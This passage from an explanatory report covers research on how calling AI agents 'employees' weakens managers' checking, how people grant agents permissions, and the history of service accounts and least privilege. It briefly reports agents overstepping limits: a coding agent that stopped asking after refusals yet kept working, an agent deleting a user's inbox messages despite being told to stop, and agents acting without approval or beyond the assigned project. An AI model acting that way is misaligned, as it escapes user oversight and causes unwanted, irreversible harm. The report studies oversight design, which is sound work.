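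On average, managers kept a similar share of responsibility for the work of Alex, a human subordinate, and ALEX-3, an AI one, so there is no sign that they felt less responsible for the AI's work. For the human's work, they assigned most of the rest to "my team", which presumably included Alex.

### Managers at firms with agents on the chart

Wiles and colleagues expected the label to matter more where people had reason to take it seriously. So they separately analysed the managers who said their firm lists AI agents on its organisation or work charts, about 23% of those surveyed. The two AI descriptions produced quite different results in this subgroup.

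| | AI tool | AI employee | Level at which the label's effect differs from its effect at other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 5% |
| Recall | 37% | 30% | 5% |
| Asked for a costly second review | 50% | 72% | 1% |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 51% | 42% | 10% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | 10% |

The last column shows how strong the evidence is that the label works differently at these firms. The lower the percentage, the stronger the evidence. It is strongest for escalation and weakest for responsibility. The share of responsibility that managers assigned to themselves fell by about 9 points, which is a large drop, but the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of firm doesn't meet the usual standard.

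In a document with 20 errors, the fall in recall means a manager catches about six instead of seven. This loss is small for one reviewer but would add up at a firm where agents draft thousands of documents.

The same managers also treated ALEX-3 differently from a human subordinate. When they thought Alex, a human, had written the drafts, their estimated F1 was about 0.49 and their estimated rate of requesting a costly review was about 36%. These figures are less certain, and the paper's text describes the human label's effect on escalation as close to zero. Still, they suggest that calling an agent an employee doesn't simply lead managers to supervise it as they would a new recruit. Wiles and colleagues conclude that AI employees occupy a "hybrid position", with managers treating them neither as tools nor as people.

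A weaker sense of accountability explains these results better than greater trust in the software does. Managers who read about ALEX-3 were no more confident about signing off the documents than the tool group was, and greater trust should have made them less eager for a second opinion. Wiles told HCAMag that the attitude was "it's already not my job". She also said that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. That assumption is closer to the trust people place in an engineer because of the role.

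The experiment can't show whether shifting responsibility to the AI made managers review poorly, because they divided up responsibility after they had finished reviewing. Managers who suspected they had done badly might have assigned more responsibility to the AI as an excuse.

### Whether a second review makes up for the missed errors

Managers who escalate more may be avoiding responsibility, or they may be responding sensibly to having reviewed the work poorly. Wiles and colleagues recorded whether each manager's decision matched how well they had done. A decision matched if the manager asked for help after catching few errors or declined it after catching many. In the subgroup with agents on charts, the share of matching decisions rose from about half with the tool to about two thirds with the AI employee.

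This doesn't mean that the label made managers better judges of their own work. Average recall in the subgroup was well under 50%, so asking for another review was usually the right decision. A group that asks more often will be right more often, even if nobody in it knows how well they did. The label made no significant difference to how well managers' decisions matched their own assessments of their performance.

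Wiles and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect in a later version of the paper, which the AI consultant and writer Ragnar Heil summarised in November 2026. They suggest that asking for a review protects the manager by creating a record that nobody signed off alone. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, says that this makes more work for somebody else in the organisation (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*).

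Whether more errors would get through in the end depends on the second reviewer. The experiment didn't include one, but a rough calculation can illustrate the possible effect. It assumes that there are 1,000 errors across the subgroup's documents and that a second reviewer catches 40% of those the first one missed.

| | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the manager catches | 370 | 299 |
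| Missed errors that reach a second reviewer | 315 | 505 |
| Errors the second reviewer catches | 126 | 202 |
| Total caught | 496 | 501 |

On these assumptions, the extra reviews almost exactly offset the weaker checking, so the firm catches about the same number of errors but carries out about 22 more reviews per 100 managers. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of the remaining errors, perhaps because they assume the manager has read the document properly, the firm catches about 465 errors with the tool and 451 with the AI employee. The label might therefore mainly create extra work rather than extra mistakes. At a firm where nobody is available for a second review, nothing would offset the weaker checking.

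### Felt and enforceable responsibility

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who people feel is responsible and who an organisation can hold responsible. When a human subordinate makes a mistake, a firm can retrain them, withhold a bonus or dismiss them. An AI agent has no pay or career to lose, and no court can hold it liable, so any responsibility a manager assigns to it stays, in practice, with the manager, their colleagues or the firm.

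One manager told the researchers that an error was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology", while acknowledging that nobody would give an AI a poor review or withhold its bonus.

Suppose a finance manager at a firm that lists AI agents on its org chart approves a budget in which ALEX-3 has counted one department's costs twice. Going by the subgroup's averages, the manager would feel 42% responsible and assign 27% of the responsibility to ALEX-3. But ALEX-3 can't answer for its 27% when the finance director asks for an explanation. If the manager felt only 42% responsible while checking the budget, they may have checked it less carefully than if they had expected to answer for all of it.

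The wedge also affects who makes the decision. Wiles and colleagues use the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to approve something, and real authority, the control that comes from having the information. A manager who signs off a budget without reading it keeps the formal authority, but whatever produced the draft has in effect decided what the budget contains. A rule that a human must approve everything can therefore stay in force while the human's influence shrinks.

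The employee label is not the only source of this gap. Managers who thought they were checking a tool's work also assigned some responsibility to the AI, about 12% at firms without agents on their charts and 19% at firms with them. Treating an agent as a tool therefore keeps most, but not all, of the responsibility with the user.

Calling the agent a contractor might narrow the gap, since a firm can withhold payment from a contractor or sue it. The experiment had no contractor group, so this is a guess.

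### Decision authority, the result closest to access

In the experiment, managers recommended how their organisation should deploy an assistant, with options ranging from full autonomy through "assistance only" to no use at all. The researchers counted full or partial decision authority as high delegation. This question about authority was the closest the experiment came to measuring access, because ALEX-3 had no login and nobody granted it permissions.

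At firms without agents on their charts, 41% of managers in the tool group recommended high delegation. The AI employee description raised this by about 6 points, which is not statistically significant, and its effect was almost the same at firms with agents on their charts. The human employee description raised it by 25 points, which is highly significant.

The second figure, 25 points, probably shows mainly that managers trust people with more authority than software. According to the paper's appendix, the question concerned "an assistant like the one they worked with". For managers in the human group, that assistant was Alex, so they were probably recommending how much authority to give a person. The main text describes the question as one about AI, which would mean that managers recommended much more authority for AI after reviewing a person's work.

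On that reading, the employee label did little to close the gap. Across all managers, the 95% interval for its effect runs from a decrease of about 2 points to an increase of 13, while the human description's effect was 23 points. Calling software an employee may persuade a few managers to give it more authority, but much less than they would give an actual employee.

At firms with agents on their org charts, the employee label went with weaker checking but no clear increase in the authority that managers recommended, so weaker oversight was not a reliable sign that managers would also recommend looser access. The permissions they would grant a real agent might differ from their recommendations, because a survey answer has no consequences and someone in IT may make the actual decision.

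### How much weight the subgroup result can bear

The results for firms with agents on their org charts come from a small number of people. Wiles and colleagues don't give the subgroup's size, but 23% of 813 is about 187 managers, or roughly 60 for each description. The 22-point difference in escalation is therefore about 13 people, and the F1 comparison uses even fewer managers because some didn't submit a review.

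The number of tests also makes a chance result more likely. The tables for the chart comparison contain 24 tests of whether the label's effect differs between the two kinds of firm. If the effect never differed, about one test would still reach the 5% level. Four reached it, which is more than chance alone would normally produce. But these results overlap, because recall is part of F1 and escalation is part of the measure of matching decisions.

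The escalation result has the strongest statistical support. If the charts did not change the label's effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 0.4% of the time. The result would remain statistically significant after a correction for the five groups of outcomes in the trial registration, but not after the strictest correction for all 24 tests. The F1 result, for which the chance is about 3%, would not remain significant after either correction.

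This subgroup comparison is stronger evidence if the researchers committed to it before seeing the data. The public part of Bedard's registration lists the three descriptions and the outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan is private. According to Heil's summary of the later version, the chart comparison was not the main one the researchers had registered. Their theory predicts the result, so the comparison isn't arbitrary, but it still needs to be tested on new data.

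Even if the result is real, the charts may not be the cause. The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions, but firms decided whether to put agents on their charts. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, being in the technology industry or firm size could explain the pattern, but none reproduced it. They don't report the same check for seniority. At firms with agents on their charts, 43% of respondents were managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30% elsewhere. Managers have more people above them to pass a document to, so describing an agent as an employee could prompt them to escalate more, whether or not agents are on the chart.

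Experience is another possible cause. Managers whose firms have real AI employees may have worked with one for months and found it reliable, which gives them a track record to draw on that other managers lack. They may therefore be in the habit of checking less, which suits the agent at their own firm but not the error-filled drafts attributed to ALEX-3 in the experiment.

The check on firm size also showed that, at firms with up to 1,000 employees, describing the AI as an employee raised its share of responsibility by about 5.5 points, which was significant at the 1% level. The description had no detectable effect on those managers' error-finding or escalation. Managers can evidently shift some of the blame to an AI without checking its work less well.

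Wiles and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the human employee group as the baseline, to test whether any subordinate would have produced the same pattern. This check offers less reassurance than it seems to, because the key figures (−0.084 for F1 and 0.251 for escalation) had to come out identical. The statistical model assumes that charts make no difference to how the label affects managers in the tool and human groups, so changing the baseline only rearranges the same equation. The separate estimates for the human group are better evidence that managers treated ALEX-3 differently from Alex, though they are noisier.

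The task lasted 20 minutes and gave managers no feedback, so it can't show whether the label's effect fades or grows as people gain experience with an agent.

### Why press reports give a different number

*Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, reported that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. O’Donnell (2026) gives the same figure in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, an article for MIT Technology Review. The figure is 16% in the March 2026 draft of the research paper and, according to HCAMag, in the 1 July version. It is 17% in the later version that Heil summarised, with the effects on escalation and responsibility unchanged.

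Nobody seems to have explained the difference, but part of it may come from the choice of measure. The draft's 16% is the relative fall in F1, which dropped by about 0.07 from 0.44. "Fewer errors identified" describes recall, which also fell by about 7 points, but from 37%, a relative fall of 19%. If the starting point is instead the statistical model's estimate of the subgroup's recall, about 39%, the relative fall is 18%. That match could be a coincidence, and whether the figure is 16%, 17% or 18% makes no practical difference.

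A much more important omission is that all of these percentages describe only the minority of managers whose firms list agents on their org charts. O'Donnell writes that "people" caught fewer errors, and Rogelberg presents the result as true of everyone who read about the AI employee. Neither mentions that the average effect was close to zero. A reader could easily conclude that calling software a colleague worsens checking at any firm, but the experiment found no such effect at firms without agents on their org charts.

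The omission probably began with the researchers' own publicity. BCG's website summary of the Harvard Business Review article doesn't mention the subgroup. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also leave it out of the short version they published through the BCG Henderson Institute, the consultancy's think tank, where they say only that humanising AI can reduce review quality. Journalists who worked from these would have had no reason to suspect a null result. Krass and HCAMag, who both discuss the research paper, report that the label made little difference to most managers.

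The 44% figure for escalation is also easy to misread. It is a relative increase, from 50% to 72% of managers in the same subgroup. It comes from the version of the question in which a second review was costly, since almost everyone asked for one when it was free.

Rogelberg also reports that people in the AI employee group were 7% more concerned about losing their roles and had 10% less trust in how their organisation would use AI. But in the March draft, about 21% of the tool group were concerned about their job security, and the AI employee description lowered this by less than one percentage point. In the survey, managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate did report more worry and less trust, so the article may have treated that correlation as a result of the experiment.

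### Related experiments and the need for a replication

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published by early December 2026. Earlier studies varied the metaphor for a chatbot, the way a writing system was presented or the rank of a robot, but none asked working managers to check an AI employee's output.

The first study in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tests whether people take more responsibility for a bad outcome when they work with an AI than with a colleague. Participants imagined assessing loan applications with one or the other, then used a slider to divide responsibility between themselves and their partner.

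This study varies the partner rather than the label, so it can't show what happens when a firm renames an AI tool. The nearest comparison in Wiles and colleagues' data is between ALEX-3, the AI employee, and Alex, the human. At firms without agents on their organisation charts, managers assigned themselves about 4 points more responsibility with ALEX-3 than with Alex. That is the direction the loan study predicts, but the difference could be chance. At firms with agents on their charts, managers assigned themselves about 6 points less with ALEX-3. If that reversal holds up, people may accept responsibility for an AI partner until their organisation gives it a formal position that seems to carry some responsibility.

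A good replication would recruit mainly from firms that list agents on their organization charts and commit to that comparison in advance. It would give the tool and the AI employee the same length of service, so that only the role differed, and add a contractor. It would also send the escalated documents to real second reviewers to find out whether they catch errors that managers miss.

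## Do people's ideas about an agent predict the permissions they grant it?

Researchers have found several predictors of the permissions people grant an AI agent, most of which concern the request or the person's habits. People allow more when an action seems harmless, reaches only a few files and fits the task. It is unclear whether they also allow more when they think of the agent as an employee, because the researchers did not test whether describing the same agent differently changed what people let it do.

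### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The AI model picks a step, such as running a command, and passes it to the software that surrounds the model. That software runs the step if the user's settings allow it and blocks it if they forbid it. Otherwise, the software pauses and shows a prompt that names the command or file. An agent that operates a browser or a desktop can work the same way, with steps such as sending a message or buying a ticket.

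The user usually has some of these choices:

- **Approve once.** The agent takes this step and asks again next time.
- **Approve always.** The agent takes similar steps without asking, for the rest of the session or longer.
- **Set a rule in advance.** The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for a whole class of actions, such as deleting files.
- **Refuse.** The software blocks the step, either this time or permanently.

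Some products also let a second AI model decide which steps need the user's approval.

When a user refuses an agent's request, the agent may look for another way to finish the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a software practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the user couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

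The product also affects how much access a person grants, so two people with the same idea of an agent could give it very different access if they use different products. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "always allow", "needs approval" and "blocked" for each tool, but under "needs approval" it once created an email draft without asking. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users could not revoke a session's access to a folder once they had granted it. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely.

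### What software practitioners say they would allow

After 18 interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The table shows some of their answers.

| Answer | Request or circumstance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | The agent runs in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
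| More likely to grant | The access has clear bounds | 81.3% |
| More likely to grant | The respondent trusts the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | The request does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Root access, which gives full control of the computer | 56.1% |

Trust in the tool or vendor is the item closest to an idea about the agent itself, and fewer people chose it than chose limits on what the agent could access. However, the percentages show how many people chose each factor and don't measure how much it changes a decision. Trust might be the deciding factor for the 57% of respondents who chose it.

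The interviews suggest that people also consider whether they could undo any damage an agent does. One practitioner relied on backups and on Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files, but still preferred to delete files personally. That person recalled an agent that had asked to delete the computer's entire C drive.

People can also grant more access than they mean to. Another practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others as well. Its permissions allowed those changes. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, would have prevented them.

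These answers are self-reports from volunteers whom the researchers recruited through personal contacts and online communities. They are also hard to reconcile. About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read requests carefully, and 21% said they approved by default. Salerno and colleagues didn't test whether people would answer differently about a tool, an employee or a contractor.

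### Sensitive data and the needs of the task

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people in the United States imagined training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a service, choosing from "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never".

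Participants chose "always" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of requests about finance. They withheld their social security number in about 46% of cases where the task required it.

Participants' understanding of the task mattered too. Wu and colleagues asked them which data they thought the assistant needed and compared the answers with what each service required. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was needed, compared with about 38% when they recognised that it wasn't. People who understand a job less well may therefore give an agent more access, whatever category they put it in.

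Five of the 20 questions included requests for data the task did not need, to test how people respond to an agent's mistakes. Among participants, 83% chose "always" at least once for the correct requests, and 74% did for the questions with mistakes. The share who chose "never" at least once rose from 68% to 79%. The drop in "always" may partly reflect the smaller number of questions with mistakes, which gave people fewer chances to choose it. The rise in "never" is more convincing because people chose it more often despite having fewer chances.

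Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict whether a person would allow or refuse a request. It used the details of the request, the person's age, education and gender, and their answers to questions about AI and privacy. Without any record of the person's earlier decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time. Always guessing "allow" would have been right slightly more often, about 69% of the time. However, the system identified most refusals, all of which that guess would have missed. Adding the person's decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised the system's accuracy to 77.7%, and adding their full history raised it to 85.1%.

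A person's past permissions predicted the next one much better than their background and stated attitudes did. Category may still have an effect, because a person's idea of the assistant may have influenced all of those past decisions. But the result suggests that a firm could learn more from a few real permission decisions than from asking staff whether they trust AI.

Attitudes seem more useful for predicting how much work people want to hand over. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about tasks in nine areas of life, from travel to mental health. People wanted AI to do more of a task if they trusted it, had used AI for that task before, expected to save money or wanted AI to take the lead. Wanting AI to lead comes closest to a mental category because it concerns the AI's role, but it is so similar to wanting AI to do more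 of the task that the link between them explains little.

Concern about privacy did not independently predict how much people wanted to delegate. This is compatible with the refusals of sensitive data that Salerno and colleagues found, because handing over a task and handing over data are separate decisions. Someone could want an agent to prepare their whole tax return and still insist on typing in their social security number themselves.

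### Rules written in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan describes a safety researcher at Meta who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her oversight depended on the agent following her instruction. The instruction did not change the agent's access, which evidently included permission to delete messages. If the surrounding software had enforced a rule against deletion, it would have blocked the action whatever the model did.

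Letting people write enforceable rules before an agent starts work therefore seems sensible. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In another, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

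| | Approve every action | AI model reviews first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share of overreach approved when the participant saw a prompt | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group that wrote rules blocked the least overreach. It blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved or rejected each action, and this difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between the rules group and the AI review group did not. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, which could have distorted the comparison, but the result was similar among the 94 people assigned at random.

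The rules gave weak protection mainly because people avoided firm decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left them to decide later. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. "Never" rules blocked another 31 overreach actions, but they also blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required. People who don't know what an agent will need may reasonably prefer to decide later.

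It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more overreach when the prompts appeared. Perhaps setting some limits made them feel the remaining requests were safe. The experiment can't test this, and these people saw prompts only for actions they had set to "ask". Participants reported high control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

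Before the simulated day began, participants also said how they wanted the agent to handle some of the same actions. The rules group later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions that they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24. If an opinion about a specific action predicts permission this poorly, a general idea such as "the agent is a tool" may well predict it even less well.

### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

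Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. They treat this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people have seen so many prompts that they stop considering them properly. Fatigue would produce a high approval rate, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if most requests were reasonable.

Yan's results suggest how often a careful user might approve an agent's requests. People who decided on every action allowed about 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach. If their agent overreached in only two of every 100 requests, they would approve about 92 of the 98 necessary actions and, on average, 0.8 of the two overreach actions. They would therefore approve about 93% of all requests while still blocking most of the overreach. Claude Code users face different requests, so the match with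 their approval rate is a coincidence, but the estimate shows why an approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests people should have refused.

Salerno and colleagues offer more direct evidence of fatigue. In their study, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Others approved prompts quickly when they had a deadline. One person instead became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

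About 32% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times, which may be a sensible adjustment of trust. But clicking "approve" on a familiar prompt provides little evidence that an agent is reliable.

Fatigue also weakens the link between what people think of an agent and what they let it do. A programmer may consider a coding agent an unreliable tool and still approve its requests all afternoon, because stopping every few seconds would defeat the purpose of using it. Someone who saw only the approval log might conclude that the programmer trusted the agent like a colleague. Salerno et al. therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

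### The same label with different meanings

Even if labels affect permissions, two people may understand the same label differently. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams used at a large technology company. Its developers designed it as a friendly, proactive teammate. It took part in team chats, filed bug reports and edited shared documents. The agent had its own account, so teams could give it the same access as a human colleague. An administrator in each team chose which folders it could open by default, and team members could share more files with it.

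The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026. One person rejected the label "teammate", saying, "My teammates are humans". One team gave its agent a name and female pronouns. Other users compared their agents to a talkative intern, a failing apprentice or a puppy.

Some of these comparisons came with tighter limits. One team treated the agent like a new hire and gave it only low-stakes work inside the team's own chats, where people could correct its mistakes. An employee normally has standing access, but a new employee often has to earn it, so comparing an agent to an employee can justify either broad or narrow permissions. These accounts are the closest that Qadri and colleagues come to showing that a category affects access. But the team may have distrusted the agent first and then used the comparison to explain its caution.

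The agent had the same access as a colleague but lacked a colleague's discretion. One employee had left an unfinished poster in a team folder and told the group that the work was going well. The agent then posted a link to the poster. It had permission to open the file, but the employee had not wanted anyone to see it yet, which a human teammate might have guessed.

Some people reduced what the agent could see without changing its permissions, for example by moving sensitive conversations about hiring to a chat it had not joined. An audit of the agent's account would show no change, so a study that measured access only by permission settings would miss some of the ways people limit an agent.

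The interviews don't show how common any of these reactions were, and Qadri and colleagues did not compare the teammate label with another. Some of the agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but a separate group of researchers designed the study and analysed the interviews.

The word "partner" is similarly ambiguous. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 first-time users of two commercial agents plan holidays, make slides and decide how to spend $2,000. Some users saw the agents as "thought partners" and others as tools for carrying out tasks. One user who saw them as partners preferred to do the groundwork and then use AI to check for anything missed. An agent used this way would need less access than a tool that books the flights, even though "partner" sounds like the more trusted role.

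Shome and colleagues did not measure which permissions people granted, but they found that experience changed how people saw the agents. Some participants first treated an agent as a tool that needed step-by-step instructions. After it did more than they expected, one described it as something like an administrative assistant. So if a survey found that people who call their agent an assistant give it more access, those people may have let the agent do more first and changed their description afterwards.

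Experienced software engineers also mix the categories. *From Correctness to Collaboration* asked 15 of them to compare AI agents with junior developers. The engineers wanted many of the same qualities in both, such as working in small steps and asking for help. But they expected juniors to learn from feedback and take charge of their own growth, and agents to improve only if their users gave them better instructions. One said that AI was "more of a tool". So even if these engineers compared an agent to a junior developer, they would not necessarily widen its access over time, as a manager might for a person.

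The same paper analysed 91 files of standing instructions that engineers had written for a coding agent. Many included instructions to leave unrelated code alone or to pause before a risky step. These show what engineers expect from an agent, but they are poor evidence of what it can access because, like the instruction to confirm before acting on the inbox, they work only if the agent follows them.

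### How much is left for the category to explain

The action an agent requests seems to predict whether people will permit it better than the category they put the agent in. When Yan's participants decided on every action, 88% of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Both actions went beyond the assigned task, and the same people judged the same agent. In the experiment with managers, describing an AI as an employee raised the share who recommended giving it substantial authority by only about 6 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of scale.

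The category could still matter by changing how people judge risk, scope or task fit. For example, people may agree that a request should fit the agent's task but disagree about what that task is. Suppose an invoice agent asks to read a supplier's past emails. A clerk who uses it as a tool for extracting amounts may refuse, because the emails are irrelevant to that task. A finance manager who thinks of it as an accounts-payable employee may approve, because chasing missing documents is part of the job. A sponsor who treats it as a contractor may approve only the emails about the invoices in the contract.

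A survey can miss the effect of the category people apply to an agent if researchers compare only respondents who agree that a request fits the task. Shaping that judgment is one of the main ways the category could influence the decision to grant permission, so the researchers might wrongly conclude that the category has no effect. They could avoid this by randomly assigning descriptions of the agent and recording every permission people grant.

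The category probably matters most when someone first decides what an agent is for, before they have a specific request to judge. A word like "employee" or "contractor" can then suggest how much access is normal and how long it should last. In a company, however, the person who thinks of the agent as a colleague may not make that decision. An administrator often sets the agent's initial access, within the options the company's account systems offer.

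## What happened when organisations gave ordinary programs their own accounts?

Long before AI agents existed, organisations gave ordinary programs, such as backup tools and web servers, their own logins, called service accounts. A service account can open the same files as a staff account, but different people usually manage it, under different rules. The history of service accounts is therefore a good test of whether an account's category decides which controls apply to it.

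### Why a program needs a login

Suppose a firm's backup program copies its invoices to a disk at 2 a.m. every night, when nobody is at a keyboard. The computer still has to check whether the program may read each file. It does this by looking up the permissions of the account making the request, so the program has to run under some account. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call whatever holds the permissions a "principal" and treat it as the unit of accountability.

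The firm could run the backup under the login of the engineer who wrote it. This is impersonation, in which a program acts under a person's login and other systems can't tell the two apart. The logs would show the engineer reading thousands of invoices in the middle of the night, and the backups would stop when the firm closed the engineer's account. The administrator's login would avoid that problem, but it can change or delete everything. A service account used only for the backup could be allowed only to read invoices and write to one disk.

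### How staff accounts and service accounts end

When the personnel department records a new hire, a change of role or a resignation, someone has a reason to open, adjust or close a staff account. In 2019, for example, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to make an identity card the main way that employees and contractors log in, and to withdraw access promptly when they leave. These instructions are in memorandum M-19-17, *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (Vought, 2019).

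Contractors get similar treatment. The *Streamline Identity Management Playbook*, a federal guide, recommends making a specific person or office responsible for each contractor's exit, including the return of the card. It adds that an uncollected card can cost the agency $3 a month. Even this small charge gives somebody a reason to notice that the contractor has left.

A service account, which a program uses to log in, isn't tied to anyone joining or leaving the firm. A developer typically creates it while installing software, and granting broad permissions is the quickest way to stop the error messages. Because no one is there to insert a card or answer a phone prompt when the program logs in, its password sits in a file that the program can read. If three other programs use the same account, changing the password stops all four until someone updates each of them. If the developer later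 leaves the firm, the account stays open because the personnel department never knew about it.

### Least privilege

The rule of least privilege would have limited these accounts to what their tasks needed. Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to "every program and every user". They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves privileged programs fewer ways to interfere with each other. It also shortens investigations of misuse, because fewer programs have any given permission.

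In their airline example, a reservation agent can book or cancel a seat for any passenger whose name the agent can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. If the police ask a reservation agent for the list, the agent can't produce it, so the request goes to the right level of management. Similarly, if the backup program runs as the administrator, a mistyped folder name could erase the ledger, whereas the same mistake under an account with limited permissions would produce an error message.

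The principle came from practical experience. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces it to a 1974 article by Saltzer about Multics, an early computer system that many people shared. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that people make mistakes when their mental image of what they want to protect differs from the mechanism they have to use. A finance manager who wants an AI agent to "handle invoices but not touch payments" faces this problem, because an administrator has to translate that into logins, groups and file permissions.

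Programs were never in a laxer category than people in theory, but in practice the controls on both were lax. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that many of the most widely used commercial batch-processing systems of 1975 could not stop a determined user from reaching everything stored on them.

### Unix and the forgotten accounts

Unix, an operating system from the same period, shows how programs gradually got their own accounts. Its co-creator Dennis Ritchie admitted that its developers had not built it with security in mind. *On the Security of UNIX* (Ritchie, 1977) explains that each file has an owner and that a program normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it. One account, the super-user, can read any file and change any permission. Ritchie called the idea of a super-user a "blemish on any protection scheme".

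Sometimes a program needs a permission that its user should not have. Ritchie's example is a game that keeps a file of high scores. The game has to update the file, but players would cheat if they could edit it. Unix lets the game's owner mark the program to run with the owner's permissions, whoever starts it, so players can change the scores only by playing.

The same feature was dangerous in programs that belonged to the super-user. An earlier Unix mail program ran with the super-user's permissions so that it could deliver to anyone's directory. This gave it far more access than it needed, and flaws in the program exposed files unrelated to mail.

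Programs that run in the background, such as web and mail servers, made the issue more pressing because they run continuously. The handbook for MicroBSD, a descendant of Unix, explains that they have separate accounts because running them all as the super-user would leave them unrestricted. At first, many of them shared an account. *Users and Groups in the Debian System*, by Hess, Watson and Mandelberg, describes two such accounts, "daemon" and "nobody", in Debian, a version of Linux.

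Sharing the "nobody" account between services defeated part of the purpose, because the account becomes more privileged as more files and processes belong to it. If five services each own 200 files through one account, a fault in any of them exposes all 1,000 files, instead of the 200 it would expose if each service had its own account. Debian's *Creating users and groups for software daemons* now tells developers to create a user for any background program that doesn't need the super-user's permissions. An installation script can do this automatically, so the person installing the software may never notice the new account.

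Some of the older accounts remained after people had forgotten what they were for. In August 2001, Debian's developers tried to list the purpose of each standard account in a discussion titled *exploring debian's users and groups*. One contributor reported that "nobody seems to have a clue what bin and sys are for". Hess and colleagues' guide still includes a guess at the purpose of the "backup" account, followed by a request for someone to confirm it.

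Removing such accounts is risky too. Debian's *README* for the software that maintains them warns that all Debian packages assume the standard accounts exist and may break unexpectedly if any are missing. Keeping an account that owns no files may be sensible, since it can do little harm. But a company could also have to choose between risking broken software and keeping an old account that can read its payroll.

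### The confused deputy

Giving a program its own permissions creates a different problem if it also does jobs for people with fewer permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how such a program destroyed a file of customer bills at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The program was a compiler, which translates code people write into a form the computer can run. Tymshare kept it in a directory called SYSX and wanted it to record usage statistics there, so the company let it write to any file in that directory. Users could also ask the compiler to write debugging notes to a file of their choice. One user entered the name of the billing file, also in SYSX. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes replaced the billing information.

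Hardy found no single faulty instruction. The compiler had permissions from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which to use for a particular file. It should have used the company's permission for the statistics and the user's for the notes.

The obvious repairs didn't work well. Banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory could have blocked legitimate requests. Tymshare added a command that let a program switch between its two sets of permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two. Whenever the company loosened the rules for opening files, it made secure programs vulnerable, and whenever it tightened them, it broke programs that people relied on. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

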